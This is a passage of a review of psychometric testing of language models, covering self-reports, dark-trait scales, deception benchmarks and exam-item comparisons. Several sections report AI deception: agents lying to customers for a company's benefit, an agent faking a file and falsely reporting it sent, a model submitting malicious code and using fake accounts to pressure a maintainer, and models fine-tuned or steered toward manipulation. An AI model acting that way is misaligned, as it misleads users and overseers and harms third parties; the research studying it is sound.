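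The choice of requests matters most for guardedness. Contreras considers this the most informative of the weak results because people rated guardedness most reliably. But he chose only four of the 20 requests to bring it out, and others, such as a request for restaurant recommendations, gave models little reason to be cautious. On the four chosen for guardedness, the correlation with self-reports was 0.35, compared with −0.14 on all 20. The higher correlation wasn't statistically significant and rested on only a few ratings per model, but self-reported caution might still predict behaviour when a request calls for caution. The average correlation across all five factors did not improve when he used only the requests chosen for each factor (0.01).

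In an earlier version of the analysis, Contreras forgot to reverse-score some items and reported a positive correlation for guardedness, which disappeared once he corrected the mistake. The average correlation remained low after the correction. There is good evidence that models' self-ratings are generally a poor guide to how they come across, but too little to tell whether any particular scale works.

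### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Kocielnik and colleagues, several of whom had worked on *The Personality Illusion*, suspected that the earlier study's questions were too general. They tested 11 models on the same four tasks, using questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, in which attitudes, social pressure and a sense of control shape people's intentions, and intentions lead to actions. For the card game, they asked whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully, rather than whether it was cautious in general. They also compared having models answer the questions and do the task in one conversation with having them do each in a separate conversation.

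The first two numeric columns below show the average correlation between a model's answers and its behaviour. The last column shows the correlation between the model's behaviour in the two arrangements, under matched settings.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Behaviour in the two arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
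| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Word association | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

In one conversation, the correlation averaged 0.40 across the first three tasks, close to the human figure of 0.47 for intentions. Even then, Big Five scores barely predicted behavior on those tasks, with correlations no higher than 0.07. Specific questions therefore predict behavior better than broad ones, as they do with people.

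But the comparison with people favours the models. Each questionnaire came in two opposite versions, such as one about avoiding losses and one about seeking gains, and Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that a model may treat the questions as a hint about how to act. The sycophancy results suggest that the questionnaire influenced the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Models gave fairly similar answers to the questionnaire whether or not the task followed in the same conversation (0.59), but their behaviour on the task with the questionnaire in the conversation was unrelated to their behaviour without it.

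A questionnaire is useful for testing a chatbot before release only if the chatbot's answers predict its behaviour in later conversations. When the questionnaire and the tasks were given in separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive average correlation between answers and behaviour across the tasks. Giving the models personas made their self-descriptions more consistent but didn't restore the correlation for any of the other nine. Confidence is the most promising exception, since attitudes towards expressing confidence accurately still predicted behaviour, with a correlation of 0.53.

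When a model expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias, its word associations were more stereotyped. The relationship was strong, but it was the reverse of what you would expect from taking the answers literally. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as consistent with theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. That explanation is hard to test here, and a link between stronger intentions and less stereotyped associations would have been at least as easy to accept as evidence that self-reports work.

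Specific wording wasn't enough in another study. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, rewrote 155 questionnaire statements as descriptions of the advice a model gives. For example, an item about trying to see the other person's side when upset became a statement about recommending that users do so. They turned the statements into 2,262 dilemmas and compared 25 models' self-ratings with their advice. The comparison used only dilemmas on which people disagreed, so that a model couldn't simply follow an obvious social norm.

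All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action in more than half the dilemmas. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the midpoint of the scale needn't correspond to choosing the impulsive action half the time. A model might generally favour thinking before acting and still recommend acting quickly in close cases. The self-ratings also often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive, empathetic or assertive advice than others, which is stronger evidence of a mismatch.

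In a July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In simulated replays, the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

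## Deception and dark-trait questionnaires

A dishonest respondent may lie on a questionnaire about dishonesty. Psychologists have several ways of dealing with this in people, but all of them rely on assumptions about what respondents know about themselves and what they want. Those assumptions may not hold for language models.

### How the scales work in people

The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a clinical questionnaire with 567 true-or-false statements, includes scales for judging whether the answers can be trusted. The Lie scale counts claims to virtues that almost nobody has, and the Defensiveness scale measures, more subtly, reluctance to admit problems. Two inconsistency scales compare answers to pairs of statements. One counts contradictions, which suggest that the respondent was careless or confused. The other counts identical answers to opposite statements, which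 suggest a habit of answering "true" or "false" whatever the statement.

A lie scale works because few people have the virtues it asks about. Suppose that 30 out of 100 job applicants are trying to look good and all 30 claim never to have been late for anything, while only 2% of the other 70 can truthfully say the same. About 96% of the applicants who make the claim are then trying to look good. But any language model could truthfully say that it has never been late, so the claim wouldn't show whether the model was trying to look good.

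*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) used 16 statements from the Marlowe–Crowne scale, a list of desirable and undesirable statements, and removed 17 about emotions, thoughts and real-world interactions that don't apply to models. A statement that does apply may still work differently for models. Few people can honestly agree with "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake", but a chatbot that apologises whenever a user corrects it perhaps could.

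Flattering answers also don't have to be lies. The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding separates impression management, a deliberate effort to look good, from self-deception, in which people sincerely think too well of themselves. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) used the inventory to correct people's answers about how often and how well they lie. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether the respondent believes the answer, which is hard to establish for a model. In *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023), OpenAI's GPT scored higher than people on impression management and lower on self-deception. The paper suggests that OpenAI's efforts to keep GPT safe may explain the high impression management score. If so, the score reflects training to be positive and helpful, and doesn't show that GPT was hiding something less flattering.

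The Short Dark Triad has no such checks. It works only if manipulative people know they are manipulative and admit it, which is more plausible in an anonymous survey than in a job interview.

### The MMPI and invented people

Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025), in *MindShift*, gave models 15 MMPI scales about problems such as depression, fears and cynicism, along with the Lie and Defensiveness scales and a scale that counts unusual answers. Each model answered as 100 invented people, each described in a few sentences about their job, family and hobbies. The researchers then added a mild or strong description of a psychological problem, or of its opposite, and repeated the test.

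Vasiliuk and colleagues concluded from three kinds of evidence that the MMPI is a valid tool for assessing personality traits in language models. First, the added descriptions changed scores in the expected direction. In large instruction-tuned models from the Qwen-2 and Llama 3 families, this happened 98% to 100% of the time for strong descriptions of a problem and 95% to 97% of the time for descriptions of its opposite. Second, Cronbach's alpha was mostly around 0.8, as it is in people. Third, the inconsistency scales identified models with unreliable answers, including Falcon 7B Instruct, which answered "true" 96% of the time.

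As in other persona studies, the score changes mainly show that the models understood the descriptions. The alphas also came from answers the models gave in character, and response bias can inflate alpha. A model that answers similar statements differently will tend to have a low alpha, so it isn't surprising that inconsistency and low alpha went together. A low inconsistency score is good evidence against random answering, but a model that lied consistently would also get a low score.

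The scores on the Lie scale are harder to interpret. Vasiliuk and colleagues found that people and models had very different averages, so they calculated norms from the models' answers, setting the average at 50 and the standard deviation at 10. A score of 67 is 1.7 standard deviations above the average for characters played by language models.

| Model | Lie | Defensiveness | Cynicism | Health concerns |
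|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 67 | 64 | 35 | 54 |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 38 | 36 | 62 | 43 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 59 | 58 | 39 | 28 |

On the MMPI, answering "false" raises the score on every Lie item, all but one of the Defensiveness items and most health items. Answering "true" raises the score on every cynicism item. A model that tends to answer "true" would therefore look candid, cynical and healthy, as Falcon did. One that tends to answer "false" would look guarded, uncynical and unhealthy, and Llama 2 Chat fits that pattern. If Llama 2 Chat had been denying its characters' problems to make them look good, its scores for health concerns should also have been low, as Mixtral's were. The high Lie scores of Llama 2 Chat and Mixtral may thus have different causes, and neither model was necessarily lying.

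Vasiliuk and colleagues also found that models with higher Defensiveness scores wrote longer answers to two sets of quiz questions, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.81. The theory of defensiveness does not predict this. Assistant training may affect both Defensiveness scores and answer length.

### Faking good and faking bad

People can raise or lower their scores when something depends on the result. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, tested whether seven models would do the same. They used TRAIT, a test built for language models, instead of the Short Dark Triad. For each dark trait, TRAIT has about 1,000 everyday scenarios with four possible responses, two of which express the trait. The score is the percentage of scenarios in which the model chooses one of those two.

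In the baseline condition, the prompt said that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them. The other prompts described a situation with something at stake:

| | Job | Legal |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to look good | Selection for a post at a psychological treatment centre | A court review of readiness to return to society |
| Reason to look bad | Selection for a leadership post that involves decisions that hurt employees | A court assessment that could lead to treatment instead of severe punishment |

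None of these prompts told the models to fake their answers. Even so, most models scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism when the prompt gave a reason to look good, especially in the job setting. Most scored higher when the prompt gave a reason to look bad, though less consistently, and the legal setting gave mixed results. Psychopathy scores changed less predictably, partly because several models started near zero and could not score much lower.

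In a further experiment, the researchers explicitly told the models to look ruthless in the job setting or mentally impaired in the legal one. In the job setting, Machiavellianism and narcissism scores rose by more than 70 percentage points in most models. In some of these tests, mostly in the legal setting, 37.4% to 61.1% of GPT-4.1's answers were missing or filtered out, but its remaining answers changed as much as almost any other model's.

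The models can apparently identify which answers look good. Okada and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of 100 personality statements, and the two models' average ratings correlated at 0.993. This ability makes faking possible, but a higher or lower score doesn't always mean a model is faking. A model might choose harsher responses for a leadership post because it treats harshness as part of the job. When a prompt tells a model to look ruthless and it does, the result mostly shows that the model can follow the instruction.

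A test can still be useful when people fake their answers. An applicant who exaggerates in an interview still has some level of the trait, and a psychologist can try to estimate it when the applicant has no reason to exaggerate. It is much less clear which conditions would reveal a model's own level. The promise of privacy in the baseline prompt is itself a cue that may lead a model to answer as a candid survey-taker would. A company that gets a low Machiavellianism score from a chatbot has therefore learned how the chatbot answers under one prompt, and would need to test it in the situations where it will be used.

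### Training models on dark answers

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) first looked for links between people's scores on the Short Dark Triad and their behaviour. They gave the questionnaire to 318 people, most of whom also completed a series of tasks. In the deception task, a participant saw the payoffs from two options and sent a message about them to someone who couldn't see the payoffs. In three trials, lying earned the participant more money at the other person's expense. In the other three, telling the truth helped the other person at little or no cost to the participant.

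The researchers then predicted questionnaire scores from all the other measures, using a regression method that drops weak predictors. Lying for gain predicted higher narcissism scores (coefficient 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.15), but the method dropped it as a predictor of Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Even for narcissism, the full set of predictors did slightly worse on new people than guessing the average score for everyone (R² = −0.09). The task gave people only three chances to lie for gain, so it may have been too short to show a real relationship. Still, these results are a poor basis for using the Short Dark Triad to predict lying in people, and its nine items about manipulation did no better than the rest.

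In the second half of the study, the researchers fine-tuned seven models on answers to older questionnaires about the three traits. The Machiavellian training set had just 36 statements, each paired with the most Machiavellian answer, and the other two had 40 and 64. The researchers then tested the models on the Short Dark Triad, which shares no items with the training sets, and on several of the tasks from the human study.

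Machiavellian training raised the average Machiavellianism score from 2.73 to 4.22 out of 5. In the deception task, the original models lied for gain in an average of 1.03 of the three trials, compared with 1.62 after narcissistic training, 1.53 after psychopathic training and 1.43 after Machiavellian training. The trained models also endorsed more harmful actions in moral dilemmas. Changing how a model describes itself can therefore change what it chooses in a game, which is a closer connection than we would expect from the weak correlations between self-reports and behaviour.

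Lulla and colleagues point out that the training sets contained no instructions to deceive, but the sets did train the models to disagree strongly with "There is no excuse for lying to someone else" and "Honesty is the best policy in all cases". Lying in a game is a small generalization from those answers. A system prompt also described the models as trained to simulate personality profiles and instructed them to emulate the matching behaviour, so they may have been playing characters.

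The resemblance to people is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper treats the large increase in lying after narcissistic training as a match for the human link between narcissism and lying. But narcissism would rank first among three traits a third of the time by chance, and its lead over psychopathy was small (1.62 lies against 1.53, with standard deviations of about 0.8). Models trained on either trait also scored higher on Machiavellianism than on the trait they were trained on. The training seems to have produced a generally unpleasant character more reliably than three distinct ones.

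### Exploiting people without lying to them

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, changed the behaviour of Llama 3.3 70B without retraining it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which are active for a recognisable subject or kind of text. To find features related to dark traits, they compared the model's activity when it answered questionnaire items as a manipulative character and as a kind one. They then strengthened three of the features that differed most, which had labels such as "manipulation and control".

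This raised the model's Short Dark Triad score from 2.56 to 3.31. On 12 new situations, where higher scores mean darker choices, its average rose from 1.38 to 2.15 out of 5. The paper's effect size of 10.62 is so large because it compares this 0.77-point rise with the tiny variation between five runs of the same model. The model became more willing to report a colleague's error for its own advantage and to take credit for a team's work. It remained completely unwilling to let a colleague take the blame or to hide a car's defect from a buyer, and its choices in the deception game didn't change. Berg and Lulla suggest that exploitation and deception may depend on separate processes in the model, perhaps because safety training has specifically targeted deception.

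However, the deception game doesn't support this conclusion. When the researchers swapped the payoffs between the two options, the model gave the same answer as before. It seems to have recommended Option B whoever benefited, so its answers couldn't show whether it would lie for gain. Prompting the model to be deeply Machiavellian raised its score on the 12 situations to 4.83 but made no difference in the game.

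That leaves the two items about blame and the car, and other results in the paper conflict with them. Strengthening the features made the model more willing to let a misunderstanding continue when it benefited from it, which Berg and Lulla count as exploitation. In a moral dilemma, the model also became willing to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. Both behaviors leave someone with a false belief. The evidence fits the narrower claim that the model became more willing to keep quiet for its own benefit but not to commit some other kinds of deception.

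Berg and Lulla collected no human data, so their study can't show whether people who exploit others also tend to deceive them. Either behaviour can clearly occur without the other, since a landlord can overcharge a desperate tenant without lying, and a friend can lie out of kindness. In the human study by Lulla and colleagues, endorsing harm for a greater good was associated with Machiavellianism, while lying for gain was weakly associated with narcissism. This hints that the two tendencies are partly separate, though approving of harm in a dilemma isn't the same as exploiting someone. To find out, researchers would need to measure both behaviours in the same people, with enough trials for reliable scores. If the two went together in people but not in models, a single dark-trait score would be less informative about a model than about a person.

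### Watching for lies

Another approach is to put a model in a situation where deception would help and record what it does. In 2024 Thilo Hagendorff published tasks in which a model could mislead someone, for example by pointing a burglar to the wrong room. Larger models were better at creating false beliefs. But misleading a burglar is arguably the right thing to do, so such a task tests a model's ability to deceive more than its inclination to.

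A false statement can also be an honest mistake. The MASK benchmark, which Ren and colleagues released in 2025, therefore establishes what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else, and counts a statement as a lie only if it contradicts that belief. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reused MASK's situations without asking for false answers and found deception in 8% to 27% of responses, depending on the model. Role-play complicates the method because a model playing a part may sincerely adopt a false belief, as *Did you lie?* (2026) notes, and its statement would then not be a lie.

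*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a benchmark that extends the idea behind MASK from single statements to whole conversations. A model works as a customer-service agent, and another AI plays the customer. Before the conversation, the researchers check that the agent knows what the customer is owed, such as a refund to their card. They then either give the agent a private business reason to prefer another outcome or tell it to deny the claim and invent an explanation. The table shows how often five of the 18 models lied to customers who started with little trust in them.

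| Model | Given a business reason | Told to lie |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 35.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.1% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.1% | 85.9% |

MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied about equally often when told to, but only DeepSeek-V4-Pro often lied without being told to. A test that only told models to deceive would have missed this difference. The same objection applies to questionnaire scores from models that researchers told to act ruthless.

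*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on everyday tasks with simulated email, shopping and payment apps, under pressures such as an order from an authority or a faulty file. An AI judge compared each model's report to the user with the record of what the model had done. One agent couldn't forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable, so it wrote its own text file under the original filename and told the user it had sent the label. The share of runs with misleading reports ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

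### Whether this is what the questionnaires measure

Machiavellian people manipulate others for their own gain, but the lies in KnownLieBench benefit the company, so a model that tells them may just be too willing to serve the company. The lying also didn't look very strategic. When the models had a business reason to lie, they lied in about a quarter of cases, whether customers were trusting or suspicious, even though suspicious customers caught far more of the lies. We might expect a skilled manipulator to lie less to suspicious customers, but the models could judge how trusting a customer was only from the conversation.

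*AgentDecept* has a different limitation. Its judge can label a report as falsification if the record contradicts an explicit claim, without separate evidence that the model knew the claim was false. Falsification made up 83% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's classified cases, and some of these may have been careless reporting, which is still bad for users but isn't manipulation.

These tests therefore don't measure the construct behind the Short Dark Triad, and they have even less in common with a lie scale, which is about how respondents present themselves. They are still better evidence than either about whether a model will mislead a customer or a user, because they test that behavior directly. Dark-trait scores could be an easier substitute if they predicted the results. Researchers could check this by giving the questionnaire and KnownLieBench to the same models in separate conversations. With the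 18 models that Liu and colleagues tested, a correlation would have to reach about 0.47 to be statistically significant. The human study gives little reason to expect a relationship that strong, so a fair test would need many more models.

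## Exams and ability batteries: comparing people and models item by item

Exams are harder to fake than questionnaires, but a chatbot and a student can earn the same total by getting different questions right. The total is then a poor guide to what else the chatbot can do. Researchers look for such differences by comparing the success rates of people and models on each question. They also check whether models that score well on one test tend to score well on others, as people do.

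### Six chatbots take a chemistry test

The most direct comparison comes from Zeinfeld and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. They had answers from 931 students to a 22-question chemistry test used as practice for a school-leaving exam, and from more than 4,800 people to the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam. All the questions were multiple-choice, and some included figures or formulas.

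The researchers tested an older and a newer chatbot from each of three companies: GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro from Google, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. They attached the whole test as a PDF and asked for a list of final answers. They did this 20 times with each chatbot, in separate sessions, and counted skipped questions as wrong.

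On the chemistry test, the published success rates average 71% for students and 76% for chatbots, but the two groups did poorly on different questions. Across the 22 questions, the correlation between the students' and chatbots' success rates is only −0.07. Two large groups of similar students would have a correlation close to 1. The estimate is rough because there are so few questions, but its 95% confidence interval, from −0.48 to 0.36, is well below 1.

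Zeinfeld and colleagues then used the Mantel–Haenszel method and logistic regression to look for DIF between students and chatbots of equal overall ability. Logistic regression flagged ten questions on each test. The table shows which group the paper lists as having the advantage on each of the ten chemistry questions under each method.

| Question | Students right | Chatbot runs right | Advantage, logistic regression | Advantage, Mantel–Haenszel |
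|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 56.3% | 86.5% | Chatbots | Students |
| 16 | 42.9% | 91.7% | Chatbots | Students |
| 17 | 48.4% | 97.9% | Chatbots | Students |
| 19 | 37.4% | 80.2% | Chatbots | Students |
| 5 | 92.1% | 80.2% | Students | Chatbots |
| 6 | 91.8% | 47.9% | Students | Chatbots |
| 7 | 96.8% | 66.7% | Students | Chatbots |
| 14 | 82.7% | 45.8% | Students | Chatbots |
| 15 | 78.3% | 36.5% | Students | Chatbots |
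| 22 | 65.8% | 24.0% | Students | Chatbots |

Two chemistry experts tried to explain the logistic regression results. They thought the chatbots did well where a question followed formal rules and where many students hold a misconception. Question 12, for example, is hard for students who think table salt consists of atoms rather than ions. Question 17 requires applying the conservation of mass to the whole experiment, not just the piece of metal. Question 16 involves tracking a solution through several changes of concentration, and question 19 is about which substance gains electrons and which loses them.

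The experts attributed the chatbots' failures on questions 6 and 7 to diagrams. One kind of diagram showed the particles in a solution but left out the solvent, a convention that students had learned to recognise. Questions 14 and 15 combine long calculations with wording that is easy to misapply. In question 14, the statement that a mole of gas fills 25 litres applies only to the gases in the reaction, not the liquids.

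These explanations are best treated as hypotheses. The experts knew which group each question favoured before they explained it, and they didn't check the questions without DIF for the same features. Questions 14 and 16 both involve several steps, yet the experts described handling such steps as a weakness of chatbots in one and a strength in the other. Their published comments also leave out question 22, which the chatbots got wrong most often.

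### Opposite directions in the two results tables

The last two columns of the table disagree in every row. The two methods also disagree about all ten questions that logistic regression flagged on the entrance exam.

For chemistry, the raw success rates agree with logistic regression about which group was favoured in all ten rows. Mantel–Haenszel flagged seven other chemistry questions, and judging by the raw rates, the paper lists the wrong group as favoured on those too. Adjusting for ability can reverse a raw difference, but the students and chatbots had similar total scores, so it is hard to see how the adjustment could have reversed all 17. Most likely, somebody swapped the two labels when preparing the Mantel–Haenszel table.

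Zeinfeld and colleagues take the disagreement as a reason to doubt the Mantel–Haenszel method. They also cite questions 6 and 7 as examples where chatbots do worse than students overall but better than students of equal ability. Neither conclusion follows if the labels are swapped.

### Twenty runs are not twenty students

To find out how often each method flags questions by mistake, the researchers replaced the chatbots with 60 randomly chosen people and repeated the analysis 50 times for each test. Both groups now came from the same population, so every flagged question was a false alarm.

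Logistic regression gave no false alarms on the entrance exam, but on the chemistry test it flagged questions 5, 9 and 10 in 8 to 11 of the 50 trials each. Success on these three questions barely correlated with success on the rest of the test (0.04 to 0.11). Zeinfeld and colleagues therefore recommend logistic regression only for questions with a correlation of at least 0.20, which would remove question 5 from the table.

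Their own counts don't support their description of Mantel–Haenszel as noisy. Its total false alarms give a rate of 2.5% on the chemistry test and 3.4% on the entrance exam, both below the 5% that the significance threshold allows. The rate for logistic regression on the chemistry test was about 3%, so logistic regression's advantage comes entirely from the entrance exam.

The placebo trials can't detect a more serious problem, because they used 60 different people, whereas the chatbot group consisted of six chatbots that each took the test 20 times. Suppose 70% of students get a question right, and a researcher picks six students at random and enters each one's answers 20 times. There is only a 32% chance that exactly four of the six got the question right. Any other result puts the group at least 13 percentage points away from 70%, which would be statistically significant if the 120 answers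 came from different people. So about two-thirds of such questions would appear to have DIF, even though the six students were ordinary. Mantel–Haenszel flagged 77% of the chemistry questions and 73% of those on the entrance exam.

A few of the differences are too large to explain this way. If half of students get question 17 right, the chance that six random students all get it right is about 1%, yet nearly every chatbot run answered it correctly. The chance that three or more of six students would fail question 6 is also about 1%. These questions probably work differently for chatbots, whereas the smaller gaps may reflect which six chatbots the researchers happened to choose.

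The group also mixes older and newer chatbots, and its scores had two separate peaks. If the newer chatbots can read the diagram in question 6 and the older ones can't, a 48% success rate doesn't describe how either set performs on that question.

### Whether people and models find the same questions hard

On larger sets of text questions, the difficulty rankings for people and models agree only a little. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models questions from four exams. Each question already had a difficulty rating based on real test-takers. They estimated each question's difficulty for models from the models' right and wrong answers, then compared the human and model rankings using a rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones).

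| Questions | Number | Rank correlation of difficulty | Questions that over 90% of models got right | Same, among the third hardest for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 667 | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT maths | 1,385 | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

On the medical exam, questions that most medical students got wrong were almost as likely as any others to be easy for nearly all the models. Few questions were easy for people but hard for the models. Among the third that people found easiest, at most 1.3% were missed by more than half the models. The chemistry test had several such questions, perhaps because it relied on diagrams. Li and colleagues had removed figure-dependent questions from the SAT reading and writing set.

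Telling the models to answer like a weak student typically changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point. They apparently couldn't, or didn't, lower their performance to fit the role.

Models can also rate how hard a question would be for people instead of answering it. In the same study, these ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with human difficulty, with GPT-4.1 highest at 0.44 and the newer GPT-5 at 0.34. The paper concludes that models' mistakes match human difficulty even less well than their ratings do. But the correlation for mistakes also averages 0.28 over the four exams, so ratings were the better match only for the better raters.

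Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, had ten models rate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national exam at the end of secondary school. The best rank correlation between a model's ratings and the questions' difficulty for students was 0.37. Every model underestimated the difficulty, most of them by about one point on a ten-point scale and OpenAI's o3 by about three. Giving every question the average difficulty would have produced a smaller typical error than any model's ratings did. In maths, students did better on questions with figures than on those without, but the models, which received written descriptions of the figures, rated the two kinds as equally hard. These results show that a model's difficulty rating is a poor substitute for trying a question out on students. The models didn't sit the exam, so the study doesn't show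 which questions they would have got wrong.

### Simulated students

Test developers would like to use models instead of students to try out new questions. In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared simulated answers with those of 536 pupils on 15 fraction-subtraction problems. They first asked each of eight model configurations 536 times to predict a typical pupil's answers.

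The simulated pupils were far too alike. The 536 real pupils produced 267 different patterns of right and wrong answers, but Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five, and 64.4% of its simulated pupils got everything right. In seven of the eight configurations, ability varied less than half as much as it did among the real pupils. Rank correlations with the items' difficulty for humans ranged from 0.00 to 0.66.

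The researchers then gave each simulated pupil a profile of five skills, such as being able to borrow from a whole number when subtracting a fraction. When each profile was as common among the simulated pupils as among the real ones, Gemini 3.0 Flash with its reasoning mode on reached a rank correlation of 0.90, up from 0.24. The lowest result was 0.45.

As with personas that answer personality inventories, much of the human pattern came from the prompt. A prompt that says a pupil can't borrow in subtraction also implies which problems the pupil will get wrong. Good results with such profiles are useful for screening new questions, but they don't mean the model itself finds borrowing hard.

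Models without profiles sometimes do match people well. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which question difficulties estimated from GPT-3.5's answers had a rank correlation of 0.87 with human difficulties, though the estimates were far from the human values in absolute terms. A weaker model may have an advantage here because it makes enough mistakes to show which questions are harder.

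### The same questions in another language

The difficulty of a question can change between languages even when the same models answer it. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested about 100 models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, on translated versions of two benchmarks. MGSM has 250 school maths problems in 11 languages. Global MMLU covers academic and professional subjects, and the researchers used 400 of its questions in seven languages.

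Some languages are harder for models overall, so Dhar and colleagues needed anchor items to put each language on the same scale as English. They used the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as anchors, then tested the rest for differential item functioning (DIF). On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM problems and 31.8% of the tested MMLU questions had significant DIF relative to English. If none of the anchors has DIF, that is about 36% of all the MGSM problems and 24% of all the MMLU questions. The rate was highest in Swahili, at 69% of the tested MMLU questions.

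The average change in difficulty between languages changed the chance of a right answer by about 22 percentage points. A school maths problem uses the same arithmetic in every language, so the changes presumably come from the translations or from what the models know of each language. Larger models may handle languages more evenly, but for the models in this study, a comparison with people would depend on the language of the test. Human norms collected in one language would be a poor standard for a model tested in another.

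### A general factor in models

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. People who score high on vocabulary, for example, tend to score high on number puzzles. Factor analysis of many such tests usually finds one general factor that accounts for 40–50% of the variation in people's scores. Psychologists call this factor g, and many regard it as general intelligence.

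*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) looked for a similar factor in 591 models from a public leaderboard. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models but removed those that seemed to be near-copies of others. All the correlations among 12 tests were positive, averaging 0.73, compared with 0.45–0.50 in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a general factor in 156 models across ten benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found one in 19 major models.

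| Respondents | Tests | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| People, in typical studies | Varies | 40–50% |
| 591 models (Ilić and Gignac) | 12 | 66% |
| 19 models (Krakauer) | 5 | 90% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable. Krakauer used principal component analysis, which counts some of the variation specific to each test as shared, especially with few tests. If every pair of tests had a correlation of 0.5, the general factor would account for 50% of the variation under factor analysis, but (1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5, or 60%, under principal component analysis with five tests. Even so, the factor in models is clearly stronger than the one in people.

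Krakauer also divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis with four benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that the general factor weakened as developers began releasing models specialised in reasoning. This is plausible, since such models might improve more in maths than in general knowledge. But the last figure comes from only four models, and in a sample that small even unrelated scores would give a first component of a little over 60% on average. Krakauer calls the results provisional for this reason. When he added models one at a time without dropping the earlier ones, the first component's share stayed above 90%.

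### What a strong first factor can reflect

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, which is enough to produce a strong general factor. In Krakauer's data, release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores on each benchmark. Suppose it accounted for 60% on every benchmark, and the benchmarks had nothing else in common. Any two would then have a correlation of 0.6, and the first principal component of five benchmarks would account for (1 + 4 × 0.6) / 5, or 68%, of the variation. A sample of children aged 5 to 15 would show the same effect, which is one reason psychologists compare children with others of the same age.

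Release date is only part of the explanation. After Krakauer removed the linear trend with release date, the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance. Some of the rest may come from differences in size and training between models released at the same time. Among Ilić and Gignac's models, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, which corresponds to about 29% of its variation. Extra parameters helped most among small models.

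Training text may also cause scores on different tests to rise together. Krakauer points out that models learn from overlapping collections of web text and that developers optimise for well-known benchmarks. A developer who gathers more and better text will probably improve a model's scores in both history and maths, even if the model handles the two subjects in entirely separate ways. Near-copies strengthen the pattern, since models adapted from one strong original tend to score highly on every test.

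Part of the gap between models and people also comes from the tests. People get tired, so human tests are short and their scores somewhat unreliable. Ilić and Gignac suggest that 0.75–0.80 is a realistic reliability for the parts of a common intelligence test. At 0.80, correlations of 0.45–0.50 between human scores would imply correlations of about 0.56–0.63 between the underlying abilities. The models' tests had a median of 300 questions and a median reliability of 0.97. They were also less varied than human tests and didn't cover spatial ability, for example. The researchers had dropped some questions that didn't correlate positively with the rest of their test, which would also have made the scores more consistent.

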